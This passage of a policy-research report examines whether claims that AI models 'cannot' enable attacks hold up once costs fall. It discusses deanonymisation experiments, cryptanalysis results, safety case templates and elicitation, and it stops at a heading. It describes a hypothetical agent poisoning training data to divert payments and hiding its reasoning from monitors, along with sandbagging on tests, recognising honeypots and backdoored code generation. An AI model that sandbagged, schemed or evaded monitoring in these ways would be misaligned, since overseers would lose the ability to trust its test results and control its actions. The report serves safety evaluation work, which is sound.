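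Their clearest example is vaccination. Reaching 80 percent of the vaccination rate needed for herd immunity does not produce 80 percent of herd immunity, because the effect appears only above a threshold. Harm from facial recognition can either grow with use or appear only at scale. If a system misidentifies people, wider use means more wrongful arrests. If cameras everywhere use it, nobody can go anywhere unrecognized, which is a different kind of harm from any number of individual mistakes.

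High volume can also change who suffers. Police have solved old murders by matching crime-scene DNA with profiles that a suspect's relatives had given to ancestry companies, so one person's test can expose a whole family. Volume can also change how an act looks. A program that copies public web pages does only what a person with a notebook could do, but without the program nobody would have collected most of that information. Some remedies also stop working at high volume. Lawsuits, which can deal with a single false statement, are nearly useless against an automated flood of them.

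This has already happened in computer security. A model that finds a flaw in a program does what human researchers have done for decades, and a few more flaws mean a little more work for the people who maintain the program. But according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), models now find so many that people are struggling to sort, confirm and repair them through the usual process. An inability argument can correctly treat each success as minor and still miss the damage that many successes together do to that process.

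### Three meanings of "cannot"

People who say that a model cannot do something may mean that it never succeeds, that it succeeds too rarely, slowly or expensively to matter, or that it succeeds only with an expert's help. System cards don't always specify which, and each claim can be wrong for different reasons.

If a model never succeeds because it lacks the skill, cheaper computing won't help an attacker, though a better model, new tools or further training might. But it is hard to know that the skill is missing. In 2026 Anthropic researchers asked Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had announced in April but not released to the public, to improve on the best known attack against a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, weakened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. At first the model would not engage with the problem and called progress impossible, writing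 that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". Testing that stopped there would have recorded a complete failure. Instead, a researcher replied that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting. After several more days and a handful of similar messages, the model had an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

A model that succeeds too rarely, slowly or expensively to be useful already has the skill, and only friction limits its use. Rarity and expense are closely related. If one attempt in a hundred works and the attacker can tell which, the low success rate only means that each success costs about a hundred times as much as an attempt. Slowness matters less when an attacker can run many copies of the model at once.

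An attacker may also need expert help, which money doesn't always buy, because experts are few and most would refuse to help with a crime. The amount of help a model needs can fall quickly. The researcher who worked with Mythos Preview on the HAWK attack, described below, knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography, and mostly gave the sort of advice a project manager gives, such as how to keep track of ideas. Checking the results can still take a lot of skill. The model needed about a week to find the AES attack, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. The model may therefore be no help to an attacker who can't tell a working method from a plausible wrong one.

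Sometimes the obstacle lies outside the model. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, asks how much a lack of knowledge limits people who want to build weapons. In one past experiment, two physicists with doctorates designed a plausible nuclear weapon from published literature. Getting the nuclear material is much harder, so a model that explains the physics removes only a small part of the difficulty. Many of the ingredients for chemical and biological weapons are easier to obtain, but the laboratory work is difficult and can be dangerous to the people doing it, so a model that teaches laboratory technique could remove a real obstacle. A developer who says that a model "cannot enable" an attack may be relying on controls over uranium, which somebody maintains, or on amateurs' lack of laboratory skill, which is a latent constraint.

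### Identifying pseudonymous users for a few dollars each

In experiments that bear on both practical obscurity and AI capability, Lermen and colleagues had language models try to identify the people behind pseudonymous online accounts. They gathered 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so their identities were known, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the material. An agent that searched the web correctly identified 226 users (67 percent), named the wrong person for 25 and declined to guess for 86. The published counts leave one user unaccounted for. When the agent gave a name, it was right 90 percent of the time. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

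Results on other data were more mixed. The agent identified between 25 and 52 percent of the users in two smaller Reddit sets. The team also tried it on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published in partly redacted form. The team judged that the agent identified nine of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, though nobody can fully confirm the matches.

In a further test, the system started from a LinkedIn profile and had to pick out the same person's account from about 89,000 on Hacker News. When the researchers allowed only one wrong answer in a hundred (99 percent precision), it found 45 percent of the matches. An older statistical technique, adapted from an attack on Netflix ratings, found 0.1 percent. More candidates made the task only a little harder. At 90 percent precision, the system found 68 percent of matches among 1,000 candidates and 55 percent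 among 89,000.

These figures are probably too high for the average pseudonymous user. People who post a link to their real name are not trying to hide, and they may reveal more about themselves in other ways. Lermen and colleagues say that the edited profiles were much easier to identify than most. In another experiment, the system used only people's opinions about movies and matched 8.5 percent of accounts at 90 percent precision. It matched 48 percent for people who had discussed at least ten of the same movies in both places. People who write little still have some protection, but it weakens as they post more.

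The models relied on the same clues that a skilled investigator would notice, but the researchers say they lowered the cost. Before such agents existed, someone could have said that pseudonymous users were safe because unmasking them was impractical. For most users that would have been true, but the reason was that investigators are expensive, not that the task was beyond anyone's ability.

Surden's least-constraint rule is hard to apply here. The researchers suggest that websites limit how fast people can collect user data, and that AI companies watch for attempts to unmask people. But they doubt that companies can reliably block these attempts, because they involve summarizing, searching and ranking, which are among the most common uses of a language model.

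### What a budget buys

The effect of a lower price is easy to calculate:

successes = (budget / cost per attempt) × success rate

Suppose someone has $10,000 to spend on unmasking people. If each attempt costs $250, perhaps for a few hours of an investigator's time, the money pays for 40 attempts. The $250 is illustrative, since Lermen and colleagues did not price human investigators. At $2 per attempt, which is within the range they reported, the same money pays for 5,000.

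| Cost per attempt | Success rate | Attempts for $10,000 | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 67% | 40 | About 27 |
| $4 | 67% | 2,500 | About 1,675 |
| $2 | 67% | 5,000 | About 3,350 |
| $2 | 1% | 5,000 | 50 |

The 67 percent success rate comes from easier-than-average profiles, so a real attacker would do worse. But as long as the success rate is the same at both prices, the drop from $250 to $2 gives an attacker 125 times as many successes for the same money, whatever that rate is.

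The last row concerns claims that a model succeeds too rarely to matter. At $2 an attempt, a tool that fails 99 times in 100 still identifies almost twice as many people as the investigator does for the same money. A success rate therefore means little in a safety argument without the cost per attempt.

The number of errors also grows with the number of attempts. The agent named the wrong person for 25 of 338 users, or about 7 percent. At that rate, 40 attempts would produce about three false identifications, and 5,000 would produce about 370. Those 370 people may never have used the forum, and some could face harassment over posts they didn't write. McKenna and Hartzog describe this change in who suffers.

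The formula assumes that the attacker doesn't run out of targets and that the cost of an attempt includes checking the answer. Checking can be the larger part of that cost. In the AES attack, validation took far more human effort than discovery. For some harms, one success is enough, so the useful figure is the expected cost of the first success rather than the number of successes. That cost is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. At $2 an attempt and a 1 percent success rate, it is $200.

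### HAWK and the price of a discovery

Anthropic has published such a price for real expert work. HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which let a computer verify who sent a message. Its designers had entered it in a competition to find signatures that even a quantum computer could not forge. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the U.S. agency that sets cryptography standards, runs the competition, and HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, using roughly $100,000 of computing.

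Cryptographers measure security by the work an attacker would have to do. They had put this at 2^64 for the smallest version of HAWK, and the attack reduced it to 2^38, about 67 million times less. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal. No one had deployed HAWK, so the attack endangered no real system. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers withdrew it from the competition on July 29, the day after Anthropic published the result.

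The $100,000 is the one-time cost of discovering the attack. Anthropic released demonstration code with its paper, so the next person who wants to attack HAWK doesn't have to find the method again. Unmasking forum users, however, costs another dollar or two for each new victim. Anyone making an inability claim based on expense should therefore distinguish the cost of finding a method from the cost of using it. If finding it is the expensive part, the protection lasts only until one well-funded group succeeds and publishes or leaks the method.

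HAWK also shows that a constraint can be designed and still rest entirely on the effort needed to overcome it. Surden lists encryption with fences because someone builds it on purpose, but most ciphers are secure only in the sense that breaking them would take too long. Unlike the courthouse file, HAWK had a published estimate of how much work breaking it would take and a group of people whose job was to attack it.

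### How fast the price falls

The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls five- to tenfold a year, according to *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. If the cost of a dangerous task fell at that rate from $100,000 today, it would be $10,000 to $20,000 in a year and $1,000 to $4,000 in two. A state or a large criminal group could afford the task today, and after two years of such declines, perhaps a teenager with a summer job could too.

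How fast costs fall depends heavily on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work on two sets of mathematics problems. The cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one set and about threefold a year on the other. A single rate is therefore unlikely to hold for all dangerous tasks.

The cost of an attack may not fall as fast as the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. Much of the fall in benchmark costs comes from distillation, which means training a small, cheap model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI warns that such models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere, and that below a certain size a model may be unable to handle long, open-ended work however well it is trained. Attacks often require such work. Benchmark prices also cover only computing, and leave out the month of checking, the laboratory and the chemicals,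 none of which get five or ten times cheaper in a year. Unlike a benchmark, the target of an attack can also change. Websites can limit automated access, and HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme.

The cost could also fall faster than the benchmark trend suggests. A published method brings the cost of discovery to almost nothing overnight, and a new model may need far fewer attempts than its predecessor. The trend shows that a margin expressed in dollars can disappear within a year or two, but it can't be used to predict when that will happen.

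### Where the comparison with privacy law holds and where it fails

AI developers can test a model before they release it, which is the strongest reason to resist the comparison. Court records spread online over decades through thousands of separate decisions, and no clerk first measured how long it took a stranger to find a file. A developer makes a single decision about releasing a model and can withhold it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company published 244 pages about the model, the first time it had issued such a document without selling the model. In late July, *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) still described it as unreleased.

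This advantage is real but brief, because withholding a model keeps only that model out of reach, and other companies are building similar ones. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, expected other developers to reach the same abilities and cited an estimate that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. A developer therefore has the most control over an ability just before the first release, and after that its control depends increasingly on what others do.

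The comparison also fails where a model lacks the skill, since more spending may not enable it to succeed. The history of court records is relevant only to claims that rest on expense or on the scarcity of experts.

In one respect the comparison understates the danger for AI. Courts digitized their records to save money and serve the public, and the loss of obscurity was a side effect. AI developers work directly on the abilities they say their models lack, because customers and attackers benefit from the same reasoning and programming skills. Anthropic says that in a single year, models went from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed for years. IAPS reports that the British government judged AI's cyber capabilities to be doubling every four months, after previously estimating eight. Developers can also produce a dangerous skill without aiming for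 it. Rescorla points out that general-purpose models can do many things nobody trained them for, and that giving an existing model new tools is often enough to add new abilities. Surden's first question, about which cost a technology lowers, is hard to answer when the technology lowers the cost of skilled work in general.

Making misuse more difficult can still be useful protection, and most security works this way. Manufacturers rate safes by how long they resist a burglar with tools, and the owner decides whether that is long enough for the police to arrive. Rescorla, a security engineer, takes this view of restrictions on sexually explicit fake images. Users who want them badly enough can run an open model on their own machines. But if the large AI services and social networks refuse to make or distribute such images, he argues, producing them becomes much harder, which could greatly reduce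 the number in circulation. He acknowledges that this approach has limits. When one well-known site for fake images shut down, some research found that the activity moved to other sites without declining overall.

The objection is sound, and it shows what was wrong with relying on practical obscurity. The effort needed to find information gave real protection for decades, but no one had estimated that effort, decided how much was enough or watched for a drop. HAWK's designers had estimated the effort an attack would take and decided how much was enough, and NIST's public competition provided the monitoring. An inability claim that rests on effort can meet the same standard if the developer states how much effort is needed and keeps checking the figure. Rescorla cites a common saying among security engineers that attacks only ever get better, so there is no reason to expect the figure to stay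 the same.

Defenders also benefit from cheaper skilled work. Programmers have long known that rewriting old software in a safer language would remove whole classes of flaws, but the labor cost too much. In 2026 the developers of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, used an Anthropic model to rewrite it in such a language in less than two weeks. Rescorla says it is still unclear whether rewrites like this make software more secure, because engineers can't carefully review so much new code. He thinks attackers have the advantage for now.

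The protection that cost provides also depends on how many times an attacker needs to succeed. Making each attempt more expensive helps most against harms that require many attempts, such as mass fraud or unmasking a whole forum, because an attacker whose attempts cost ten times as much can reach roughly a tenth as many victims. It helps much less against a well-funded group that needs to succeed only once. For chemical and biological weapons, Rescorla expects such groups to use open models whatever the large companies do. He would therefore put most of the defense outside the model, by restricting the ingredients, detecting attempts to buy them and screening the orders that laboratories receive for dangerous material.

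## Writing an inability argument step by step

A developer that says its model cannot help attackers has to set out its reasoning so that someone else can check it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows one way to do this. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote it with the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. It covers hacking because researchers understand the near-term risks of hacking relatively well. According to the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, writing the argument out makes it easier to see where people disagree and how the argument might fail for later models.

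### Claims, Arguments, Evidence

The template uses a notation from safety engineering called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which engineers usually draw as a tree. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model cannot find flaws in this software". Evidence, such as a test result, supports a claim directly. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe an argument as the rule that connects evidence to claims. It explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish the claim above it.

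Most arguments in the template are decompositions or substitutions. A decomposition splits a claim into parts, so a claim about all cyberattacks becomes one claim for each kind of attack. A substitution replaces an untestable claim with a similar, testable one, so "the model is bad at finding flaws" becomes "the model failed these exercises". Each step needs a side-claim stating its assumption. The decomposition here assumes that the list of kinds of attack is complete, and the substitution assumes that the exercises resemble real attacks.

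The writers also attach defeaters, which are specific doubts that would invalidate a step if true. One defeater in the template is that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly.

### From the top claim to a test score

The developer begins with the top claim, that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues leave others to decide what is acceptable, because that also depends on the system's benefits. Their template divides the risk into known kinds of attack and kinds nobody has seen yet. A developer can list the known kinds and test for them. For the rest, the template relies on monitoring, a plan for revising the safety case and a procedure for taking the model offline. This part is a control argument, because it depends on what the developer does. It fails for open weights, because the developer cannot recall them.

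For known attacks, the developer writes risk models, each combining an attacker, a means of harm and a target. The template ranks attackers in seven tiers. The lowest four, from a novice without technical skills to a professional with up to ten years' experience, can spend at most $1,000 on an attack. The highest is a state that spends between $10 million and $1 billion on one operation. In the template, "uplift" means that the AI model raises an attacker to the level of a higher tier.

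Testing every combination would take too long, so the developer tests the ones that require the least sophisticated abilities. A model that cannot help with a basic attack probably cannot help with a harder one. This step is weaker for models with uneven abilities, because an expert might do the basic work themselves and use the model only for the parts it does well.

Next, the developer chooses proxy tasks. The template uses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding software flaws and one for exploiting them. The pass mark should come from experiments that measure how people in each tier score without the model. The developer has to justify both the tasks and the pass mark.

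Evaluators also need to justify the evaluation setting. They can let the model work alone, let a person give it hints, or compare how people do with and without it. Testing the model alone matters even when the attacker is human, because someone with technical skills could build an agent from the model that is more capable than they are. The last step connects the result to the claim by showing that the model scored below the pass mark and that the evaluators drew out its full ability.

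### An invented example

Suppose a company wants to sell access to Heron, a small coding model invented for this example. The example uses a small model because an inability argument would not work for the leading models of 2026, which already find software flaws that experts have missed. The company's top claim is that selling access to Heron for six months poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

For its easiest risk model, the company chooses an attacker the template calls a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, with $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The target is a water company. In trials without Heron, such people solve one of 20 discovery challenges on average. Cybersecurity apprentices, the next tier up, solve ten. The company sets the pass mark at eight to leave a margin, and applies it to the exploitation challenges as well. It will treat the claim as having failed if there is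 a pass on either set, because an attacker might get the other half of the work done elsewhere.

A real attacker can spend the whole budget on one target, so the company lets Heron use up to $1,000 of computing on each challenge and try again whenever it fails. Heron solves two discovery challenges with $10 each, four with $100 and six with $1,000. It solves three exploitation challenges with $100 each and still three with $1,000.

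The table adds three entries to each sub-claim: the barrier it rests on, what it currently takes to overcome that barrier, and what would remove the barrier. All the figures are invented. The three entries are this report's addition to the template, and nobody has tested them in a real safety case. The idea for them comes from the history of court records, where nobody kept track of the effort that protected the records.

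| Sub-claim | Barrier | Present price | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known attacks:** Heron raises no attacker to a higher tier, even without safeguards. | Heron's weak hacking skills | About $10,000 per target, judging by the discovery tests | The failure of any claim below about known attacks |
| **New kinds of attack:** The company would notice one and switch Heron off before it did serious harm. | Monitoring and a shutdown procedure | Going unnoticed for a week | Theft of the weights, or managers who refuse to switch off a profitable product |
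| **Easiest risk model:** With Heron, a non-expert cannot attack a water company as well as an apprentice can. | The non-expert cannot correct Heron's mistakes | $5,000 for an apprentice's help | A free guide to correcting those mistakes |
| **Harder attacks:** If Heron cannot help with this attack, it cannot give dangerous help with harder ones. | Harder attacks also need basic skills | An expert's wages | An expert who uses Heron only for what it does well |
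| **Discovery:** With $1,000 per challenge, Heron solves fewer than eight of 20. | The cost of repeated attempts | About $10,000 per challenge | Cheaper computing, or a tool that wastes fewer attempts |
| **Exploitation:** With $1,000 per challenge, Heron solves fewer than eight of 20. | A skill that Heron seems to lack | Unknown, since spending more made no difference | Further training, or another program that does this part |
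| **Tasks and pass mark:** A model that scores below eight would also fail to bring a non-expert up to apprentice level against a real water company. | Real equipment is less well documented than practice systems | Several weeks of looking for manuals | A manufacturer that puts its manuals online |
| **Evaluation setting:** Heron had the best tools and training that this attacker could get. | The work of building better tools | $50,000 of engineers' time | An engineer who gives better tools away |
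| **Result:** Heron solved six discovery and three exploitation challenges, and an outside reviewer confirmed the scores. | None, since this is a past event | None | Only the discovery of a mistake in the scoring |

Using the template alone, the company would record that six is less than eight. The added entries show that the discovery claim rests on money. Each tenfold increase in spending let Heron solve two more challenges, so if that trend continued, $10,000 per challenge would bring it to the pass mark. The time until this falls to the attacker's $1,000 budget is

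months = 12 × log(present price / budget) / log(yearly fall in price)

It would take 12 to 17 months at the five- to tenfold yearly fall in price that Epoch AI reports for AI performance in general. Even at the faster rate, the price after six months would be about $3,200, so the six-month claim has some margin, unlike an open-ended one.

The estimate is rough. It extends a trend from three points. Much of the general fall in prices comes from newer models, so the cost of running Heron itself would probably fall more slowly. A better tool could also suddenly cut the number of attempts needed. For exploitation, the company cannot make even a rough estimate, because spending more did not help, so it should watch for new training methods and tools rather than rely on a price.

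The entries take work to fill in, and many of the prices would be guesses. A published list of what would defeat each barrier could also help attackers, so a developer might show the full table only to reviewers.

### How much to claim

A broad claim, such as "this model poses no cyber risk", is the most useful to a customer but is hard to support. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare it with a weaker claim, that the chance of harm above a stated sum is below a stated percentage. A developer can have more confidence in the weaker claim. But readers, or the developer itself, may treat a narrow claim as a broad one. Barrett and colleagues warn that a word like "uplift" can have a stricter meaning at the top of the argument than at the bottom, which makes the argument invalid. A narrow claim is usually the better choice if the developer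 also lists the attackers and harms the claim leaves out.

Companies that build products on someone else's model have a good reason to want a broad claim, because they buy the model without the developer's staff or monitoring. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Google DeepMind's published inability case assumed this kind of oversight, so it was arguably a control case. A true inability case would be very useful to these companies, but according to the same paper, developers will probably no longer be able to make one for the most capable models.

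The developer also has to decide whether the claim covers the bare model or the model with tools. Tests of the bare model are cheaper and easier to repeat, but attackers will use whatever tools they can get. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* lists a serious open doubt about whether tools, memory and accumulated context might give a model stealth that it lacked during evaluation. The template therefore calls for tests with the tools and extra training that the attacker could realistically add, which means modest efforts for a novice and the best available methods for a state. A claim about the bare model makes sense only if the model will run without tools, and someone has to make sure that it does.

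A developer does not have to renew an open-ended claim. Developers who publish weights need such a claim most, because they cannot withdraw the model when a claim expires, and Goemans and colleagues accept that such a release calls for more foresight. In other cases a fixed period is safer, especially for claims that rest on price. In a trial of the method in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component*, a fictional robotics company limits its claim about an AI programmer to three months. If the underlying model changes sooner, the company must check the claim again before the new version may add code to its products. A good claim names both an expiry date and the events that would end it sooner, because someone could release a tool that undermines the claim the day after it is made.

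### Unable to scheme, or unable to do harm by scheming

Heron's safety case concerns people who misuse a model. If the worry is that the model itself might covertly pursue aims its developer did not intend, the developer can make two different inability claims. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, separate them by breaking the risk into three factors:

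P(harm from scheming) = P(it can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(it causes harm, if it does)

A scheming inability argument is meant to show that the first factor is low. To scheme, a model must realize that someone with opposing goals has influence over it. It must then conclude that it should play along for now, evade or disempower that person, or change their goals, and it must be able to do so. A harm inability argument is meant to show that the third factor is low because the model could not cause an unacceptable outcome, even if it schemed and nobody tried to stop it. The evidence comes from tests of abilities such as sabotaging AI research, hacking, or persuading a powerful person to do something extreme.

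Scheming inability covers many kinds of harm with one claim, whereas harm inability needs a complete list of the ways the model could do damage. But scheming inability assumes that the harm requires scheming. Researchers have trained models to insert security flaws into code under certain conditions, and someone could secretly train a model to do this even if it could never have thought of the plan on its own. Harm inability can also be limited to one use of the model. For example, a highly persuasive model could not persuade anyone if it were used only to sort documents into categories and had no space to write anything else.

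Balesni and colleagues try both arguments on an imagined AI agent inside an AI company. It can do six to eight hours of a research engineer's work without help, and prepares training data for other models. They expected developers to have such agents by early 2026. The agent might alter the data so that a model trained to copy invoices into spreadsheets would send payments to an account the agent controls. It passes most tests of whether it can scheme in ways a monitor could see, and shows some ability to disguise its reasoning. Because nobody watches it all the time, the scheming inability argument fails. When evaluators tell it to carry out the attack in a simulation, it succeeds about half the time, so the harm inability argument fails too. The company has to rely on monitoring, which in the scenario reduces the chance of a successful attack to about 0.75 percent.

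### What the template leaves open

The template does not say how capable is too capable, and the AI Security Institute says it did not consider what the right thresholds would be. It does say that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach them. Near a threshold, small doubts matter more: whether the tests reflect real abilities, whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the model is deliberately underperforming. Heron's score of six out of 20, against a pass mark of eight, is therefore weak support for an inability argument, while a score of one would have been strong support. For more capable models, the Institute expects developers to add arguments about safeguards.

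Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their claims are simply true or false, although a developer will be surer of some than of others. Barrett and colleagues calculated what this means for a small part of the template with seven components, all of which had to be true. If the components are independent, confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each:

0.993 × 0.993 × … (seven times) ≈ 0.95

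A developer who wants to be 95 percent confident in the whole argument must be 99.3 percent confident in every part. With 95 percent confidence in each part, confidence in the whole drops to about 70 percent. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim could raise that confidence. Many safety practitioners distrust such figures, though. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom had a negative view of numerical methods and one a positive view. The calculation is more useful for finding the weakest part of an argument than for deciding whether to release a model.

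The definition of uplift creates another limit. A model that lets an expert attack ten times as many companies could pass every test in the template, because it raises nobody to a higher tier. Goemans and colleagues say that future versions should cover larger and more frequent attacks. Recording the cost of each attempt would be a first step toward that.

They also doubt that a developer can ever show that its list of risk models is complete, and say this may be the central difficulty for AI safety cases.

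### The safety engineers' criticism

Feakins and colleagues point out that the template gives evidence for its claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of attack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. They rightly consider this a basic mistake. Barrett and colleagues show what the missing argument might look like. In their hypothetical version, the company can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. No past attack of a new kind caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection, so the company concludes that one made possible by the model would not either. Writing the argument down makes the doubts easy to see. Managers might ignore the emergency procedure under pressure, attackers might stay hidden for months, and future attacks might do damage faster than past ones.

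The engineers' wider objection is that AI developers skip most of the work that should come before a safety case. In other industries, a company first identifies the hazards and removes those it can. It then reduces the remaining risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than it was worth, a standard known in Britain as "as low as reasonably practicable". Finally, a named person accepts responsibility for the risk that is left. Feakins and colleagues warn that without this work, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision the company has already made. They accept that the tests in AI safety cases are rigorous and could be an important part of a fuller process.

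One reply is that AI developers cannot follow the older method closely. Lee and colleagues point out that engineers design an aircraft system to a specification, whereas AI developers discover what a model can do after training it. A model's behavior also depends on prompts and tools, and a supplier may update the model without telling the companies that use it. Late testing is therefore unavoidable. The AI Security Institute also presents the template as only part of a safety case, and says a full one would cover matters such as staff training and the organization's safety culture.

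For this reason, developers must test at the end, but they should also act earlier. They choose the training data, for example, and Feakins and colleagues suggest changing it to limit what a model learns about weapons. A developer that did so would have designed the model's ignorance as a constraint, and its staff could check whether that constraint still held. Further training might restore the knowledge, so the developer would still have to test for it.

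## Testing whether a failed evaluation shows inability

Heron, the invented coding model, did no better on the exploitation challenges when its developer spent ten times as much, and the developer took that as a sign that the model lacked the skill. That inference is risky because, although a pass proves an ability, a failure can also come from bad luck, weak elicitation, sandbagging or a test that has little to do with the real task. Repeating the test helps rule out bad luck, but not the other causes.

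### Ruling out bad luck

A model that succeeds at a task 5 percent of the time will fail 20 tries in a row more than a third of the time. An evaluator who stopped there could easily report a complete failure. To guard against this, evaluators can calculate the highest success rate that a run of failures leaves open. If a model succeeds with probability p on each try, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound:

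upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If the true rate were higher than this, n straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty.

After 50 failures and no successes, the upper bound on the success rate is 5.8 percent. The true rate may be zero or 5.8 percent, and the result is consistent with either. If it is 5.8 percent, 100 further tries would have a 99.75 percent chance of producing at least one success. At $2 per try, as in the experiments on forum users, those tries would cost $200.

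| Failures in a row | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 100 further tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.99% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.75% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

Cutting the bound to a tenth takes ten times as many tries. Where a failure could cause severe harm, safety engineers typically have to demonstrate failure probabilities of around one in a billion, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. No known method can demonstrate this for conventional systems by testing their behavior alone. By the formula above, doing so would take about three billion tries without a single success.

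The formula also assumes that the tries are independent and that each has the same chance of success. Evaluations often violate this. Fifty runs with the same bad prompt share the same flaw, so they may provide little more evidence than one run. Attackers can also learn from each failure and change their approach, which can raise their chance of success with each try. In other cases, the formula can overstate the risk. If the model lacks a piece of knowledge that the task requires, the next 100 tries will probably fail for the same reason as the first 50. The bound therefore applies to how often the model might succeed if somebody reran the same test, not to how often it might succeed on a better one.

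### Drawing out the best performance

Better tests can produce very different results from the same model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case from computer security. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the memory flaws of one common type. With new scaffolding from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. An inability claim based on the first result would have been shown to be badly wrong within months.

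*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) is a more recent example, from biology. It contains 20 tasks built from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics work. In each task, an AI agent receives the information that a laboratory had at a particular moment and must choose the next experiment. Graders compare its choice with the laboratory's decision, using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

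The agents scored 41 percent, but one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge they needed. Whether the low score shows inability therefore depends on who is using the agent. An experienced biologist could supply the hint, while a beginner probably wouldn't know what to point out. A safety case could cite the score as evidence about beginners, but it would be weak evidence about trained users. The figure is also fairly rough, since each agent attempted each task only once, and the company that published the benchmark also built it.

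People can also limit elicitation. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with language models to novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

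As a precaution, evaluators can increase the effort in stages and record the score at each stage, as Heron's developer did. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, they have found no limit. A score that stops rising is better evidence of inability, but only for the methods they tried. For example, Claude Mythos Preview's work on AES had stalled until a researcher told the model to keep going.

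### Sandbagging and awareness of being tested

The formula for bad luck assumes that each failure is an accident. If a model is sandbagging, or failing on purpose, a thousand failures are no better evidence of inability than ten, because the model can fail every time it is tested. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a system that recognizes a test of its hacking ability and deliberately does badly. Its developer might then adopt security measures too weak for what the system can do.

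Some researchers have proposed a remedy in which evaluators train the model further on examples of good performance and see whether its score jumps. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work where people can supply the examples, as they can for known kinds of software flaw. It does not work for abilities that no human has, or for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, because there are no examples to train on. Further training is therefore a reasonable check on whether a model can teach a novice something experts already know, but a poor check on whether a model can find a new attack, as Mythos Preview did with HAWK.

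If a model becomes more cautious whenever a situation looks artificial, its test scores will understate what it does in ordinary use, even if it isn't hiding anything. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists this among the open doubts about inability arguments and rates it as highly serious. It considers the doubt inapplicable to the control measures in its example. That makes sense, because a program that checks every line of code a model submits can catch a bad one regardless of how the model behaved during testing.

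Evaluators also build honeypots, situations in which a model could apparently do harm unobserved. A model that doesn't take the opportunity may be harmless, or it may have recognized the trap. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that honeypots can demonstrate misalignment but never provide robust evidence against it.

### When the proxy task misses the real one

Even when a model performs at its best, a poor proxy task can give a misleading result. In biology, the usual worry has been that written tests overstate the danger. In a post for METR (2026), one of the researchers behind a later laboratory trial recalls that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether that would help a beginner in the laboratory. Avoiding a failed experiment takes steady hands and a sense of what healthy cells look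 like, as well as the knowledge needed to answer questions about the failure.

Proxy tasks can also err in the other direction. They may be too narrow, or a real setting may allow an approach that the evaluators never considered. When a task requires several skills, a model can fail it because it lacks a skill unrelated to the danger. This last problem recurs throughout Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the public attempts to argue that a model is safe because it failed tests, this is the most detailed one that outsiders have examined closely.

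### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

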